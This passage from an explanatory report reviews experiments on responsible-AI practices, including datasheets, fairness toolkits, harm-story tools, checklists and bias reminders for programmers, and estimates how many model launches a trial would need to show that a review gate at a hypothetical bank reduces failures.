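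The survey gives Calder good reason not to accept "the validator looked at the SHAP charts" as a completed check. But its participants were rating an imaginary launch, which is different from signing off a real one, and they could not run their own tests on the data. Everyone in both studies had an explanation tool, so neither study can show whether people would have caught fewer faults without one.

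### Raising ethical problems without being asked

In *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, Boyd (2020) asked 23 machine learning engineers to plan a face recognition system for a chain of jewellery shops that wanted to identify repeat thieves and suspicious behaviour. The engineers received 171 photographs, about 89% of which showed people who appeared to be white. Boyd randomly chose 11 engineers to receive a datasheet for the photographs, and the other 12 worked without one. Everyone thought aloud for about 25 minutes and then answered questions, the last of which was directly about ethical or legal issues.

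| When the engineer first raised an ethical issue | With a datasheet | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| While working, without being asked | 7 | 4 |
| During the interview, before the question about ethics | 1 | 3 |
| In answer to the question about ethics | 2 | 5 |
| Never | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 11 | 12 |

The datasheet may have helped, but the evidence is weak. If it made no difference, chance would still put at least seven of the 11 people who spoke up in the datasheet group about 15% of the time. The datasheet also stated that the photographs came mostly from white men and that the people in them might not have agreed to their use. A datasheet by a less candid author might not have prompted anyone to speak up. This experiment appears to be the documentation study that Winecoff and Bogen described, so it should not count as extra evidence.

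The four engineers who suggested finding different photographs all had the datasheet, but an engineer without one considered stopping the project altogether.

By the end of the interview, all 12 engineers without a datasheet had named an ethical issue. The only person who never named one had received a datasheet but not opened it. A reviewer's questions might therefore have much of the effect of a datasheet.

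However, Boyd's engineers had no launch date to meet. In *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe a very different response in meetings they observed at a technology organisation in 2023. Its governance team provided templates, training and personal coaching, but when asked about possible concerns, one data scientist immediately replied, "there are no responsible AI concerns for this project." Another team filled in its templates after the work was done, to show clients that it had complied.

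### What a fairness toolkit draws attention to

A toolkit may hold people's attention on fairness better than a question does, because it gives them something to do. In *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?*, Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues (2023) asked 30 practitioners to talk through how they would build a model to predict which patients would soon return to hospital. Twenty had already used Fairlearn or AIF360 and had the toolkit available. The other ten started without one, took a tutorial, and then planned a similar model to predict how much medical care people would use.

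Before the tutorial, the ten newcomers rarely thought about whether the model's results would be fair. Afterwards, they compared fairness measures and discussed how much accuracy they might give up. The researchers saw no sign that the toolkits made anyone more or less likely to consider wider harms, such as whether the hospital should use a model for this purpose at all.

Six of the ten newcomers used the toolkits uncritically, compared with four of the nine people with moderate experience of fairness work and two of the 11 with the most.

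The before-and-after comparison probably overstates the toolkits' effect, because the researchers also asked the newcomers about fairness and harm during the same session. Some participants said this discussion had influenced them more than the toolkit had. In a better test, researchers would ask everyone the same questions and then give the toolkit to a random half of them for the second task.

### Getting reluctant staff to take a review seriously

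Nahar, Yang and colleagues thought that a reason to care would help the data scientists they had observed more than another template would. They built a tool that uses a language model to write short stories about harm the user's own product could cause. In one example, maintenance software learns that few people use a building's accessible lift and delays its repairs, until the lift traps the disabled employee who depends on it.

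Nahar and colleagues tested carefully constructed stories with 29 practitioners, most of whom had no particular interest in responsible AI. Everyone worked on an impact assessment, a form for recording whom a system could harm and how. Some saw the carefully constructed stories, and others saw ordinary ones written from a simple prompt. The researchers report that the first group spent ten times as long identifying harms and found five times as many new categories of harm.

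These effects are large, but a longer list isn't necessarily better. The tool favours surprising and severe stories, whether or not they are likely. Calder's staff might spend an afternoon on a freak accident and overlook that their model underestimates defaults among people with short credit histories. The experiment also doesn't show whether the stories would still hold people's attention by the tenth review.

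Box-ticking is a problem outside companies too. *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (2026) examined researchers' checklist answers at EMNLP 2025, a conference on language processing. It found that 53% of authors dismissed possible risks or social effects of their work, and that about 45% of the explanations for answering "no" were very short or empty. Some of this research may really have carried little risk. The paper also doesn't compare these authors with others who had no checklist, so it can't show whether the checklist helped.

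Other recent experiments test tools that help people write or read a risk assessment:

- *RiskRAG* (2025) had participants rate two kinds of risk report in random order. They preferred the new kind for its range of risks and its advice on reducing them.
- *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026) recruited 90 people working in law or AI engineering. It scored the benefits, risks and remedies they listed for qualities such as plausibility and novelty.
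- *RiskLens* (2026) had people draw how they would assess a product's risks, use the tool, and then revise their drawing. Some people would improve a drawing on a second attempt anyway.
- *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) includes a study of four practitioners linked to one e-commerce platform, who compared auditing generative AI with and without AI assistance. Four people can identify what is awkward about a tool, but they can't establish whether it catches more failures.

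A team could do well on any of these measures and still launch a harmful product, since it might write an excellent assessment and not act on it.

### Whether reminders and advice make a model fairer

Researchers have to test a product to find out whether an intervention changes it. In *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) asked about 400 programmers to each build a model that predicted people's maths scores from details on a job application. Each programmer then used their model to predict scores for the same 20,000 people, whose real scores the researchers knew. The researchers could also change only a person's sex and see whether the prediction changed.

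They randomly divided the programmers into four groups:

| Training data | Extra help |
|---|---|
| Skewed sample | None |
| Representative sample | None |
| Skewed sample | A reminder that algorithms can be biased |
| Skewed sample | The reminder and a plain-language guide to correcting a skewed sample |

Better data reduced bias the most. About a third of the benefit came from the programmers' behaviour, because those with representative data worked longer and responded more to rewards for accuracy.

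The reminder made models more accurate, mainly by making their errors less erratic, but had little effect on bias. Most people who received the guide did not follow its advice, and their models were worse than those of people who had received only the reminder. Those who understood the guide did reduce bias, but they may have been better programmers to begin with, since the researchers could randomise only who received the guide.

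Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that women or programmers from ethnic minorities wrote less biased code, as a manager might hope when hiring a more diverse team. But two men's models were more likely to make similar errors than a man's and a woman's, so averaging a man's predictions with a woman's improved accuracy.

Most of the programmers were taking a university machine learning course and did the task as graded homework. Cowgill and Dell'Acqua (2019) had also planned to hire 200 freelancers, according to the registration of *Biased Programmers?*, but the experiment included only 60. Professionals might follow a technical guide more often than students, especially if a reviewer checked that they had.

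If the result holds at a bank, Calder should ask about its data before anyone trains a model, because a reminder just before launch would probably do little to make the model fairer. Better data would be expensive, though, because a representative sample would require the bank to lend to some people it would normally refuse.

### Why harm after launch is hard to measure

Cowgill and colleagues could measure every error because they already had the right answers. A company that wants to know whether its gate prevents serious failures has to wait for failures, which are rare. In the earlier Calder example, a review cuts the chance of a serious failure from 2% of launches to 1%. If researchers could randomly assign launches to a gate or to no gate, they could count the failures in each group.

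They would typically want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. They would also use a 5% significance level, meaning that a useless gate would appear to have an effect only 5% of the time. If p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates without and with the gate, the number of launches needed in each group is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

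The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With failure rates of 2% and 1%, the calculation is:

n = 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0099) ÷ 0.0001 ≈ 2,300

The two groups together would need about 4,600 launches. Calder launches 20 models a year, so it would take the bank 230 years.

| Failure rate without a gate | Failure rate with a gate | Launches needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
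| 2% | 1% | 2,300 |
| 2% | 1.4% | 7,300 |
| 20% | 10% | 200 |

The second row shows what happens if staff bypass the gate. In the earlier survey example, eight of Calder's 20 launches went ahead without a full review. If those eight kept a 2% chance of failure and the other 12 had a 1% chance, the average would be 1.4%. Bypassing the gate would therefore make it less useful and more than triple the number of launches needed to detect its effect.

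A small trial could easily give the wrong answer. With 100 launches in each group, there is about a 40% chance that the group with the gate would have at least as many failures as the group without it.

Comparing companies' existing records would avoid the wait, but it can make reviews look harmful because companies tend to review their most dangerous models. Suppose Calder's high-risk models would fail 4% of the time without a review and 2% with one, while its low-risk models skip the review and fail 1% of the time. The reviewed models would fail twice as often as the unreviewed ones, even though the review had halved their failures. A company with a gate may also record more failures because it detects more of them.

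A trial should also record how many good models the gate delayed or blocked, because a gate that stopped every launch would cut failures to zero.

### Designs that could work

Deng and colleagues urge researchers to evaluate interventions inside real organisations rather than only list known problems. One way is to introduce a gate in some divisions before others. Calder could draw lots to decide the order, then start its fairness test in, say, personal loans in January, car loans in July and credit cards the following January. Until it started, each division would serve as a comparison for those that already had. All three would face the same economy, so a recession would be less likely to distort the result. Managers may also accept this more readily than a trial that leaves some divisions without the gate permanently. The bank could delay only a check that the law didn't already require.

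Teams might rush to launch before their division's start date, so researchers should look for a burst of launches just before that date. Staff who move between divisions could also take the new test with them, making the groups more alike.

Three divisions would still be far too few to detect a change in serious failures. Launches in one division share data and staff, so they tend to have similar results. If each division contributed 20 launches and their results had a correlation of 0.05, the trial would need nearly twice as many launches as the formula gives. Researchers could instead have an independent team retest every model six months after launch and count those that broke the bank's own limits. If 20% of models broke a limit without the gate and 10% did with it, a trial would need about 200 launches in each group before allowing for this correlation. Counting broken limits comes much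 closer to measuring harm than counting completed forms, though a model can break a limit without harming anyone.

Planting known faults would give a quicker answer. As Kaur and colleagues did, someone at Calder could damage copies of real models, for instance by filling in missing transaction scores wrongly, and mix them with sound copies. The reviewers would know that some models contained planted faults but not which ones. The sound copies would expose a reviewer who caught every fault by rejecting everything. One person outside the review would keep a list of the damaged copies and make sure that none reached customers.

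This method needs a much smaller sample because every damaged model contains a fault to find. If a new checklist raised the share of faults that reviewers caught from 50% to 75%, about 55 independent reviews of damaged models in each group would be enough to detect the improvement.

Catching a fault prevents harm only if somebody acts on it. If reviewers caught 75% of serious faults and the bank fixed the model or stopped its launch in two-thirds of those cases, the gate would prevent half of the failures that serious faults would otherwise cause. Calder could estimate the share caught by planting faults, and the share acted on from its records of real findings. The test would not cover kinds of faults that nobody had thought to plant, and reviewers might be more alert during a test than in an ordinary week.

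Companies would have to pool their records to measure serious failures directly. A hundred lenders that each launched 20 models a year could supply 4,600 launches in a little over two years, though researchers would still have to wait for loans to default. The lenders would need to agree on what counts as a serious failure and report every launch, because researchers can't calculate a failure rate from failures alone. They could also choose at random when each lender introduces its gate, which would make the comparison much fairer than if lenders decided for themselves whether to adopt one.

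The lenders' lawyers might object because a record of failures could become evidence in a lawsuit. Some employers' lawyers probably objected to publishing bias audits in New York for the same reason. An independent body could hold the records and publish only the totals, but before joining, the lenders would need to know whether a court could order it to hand over the individual records.
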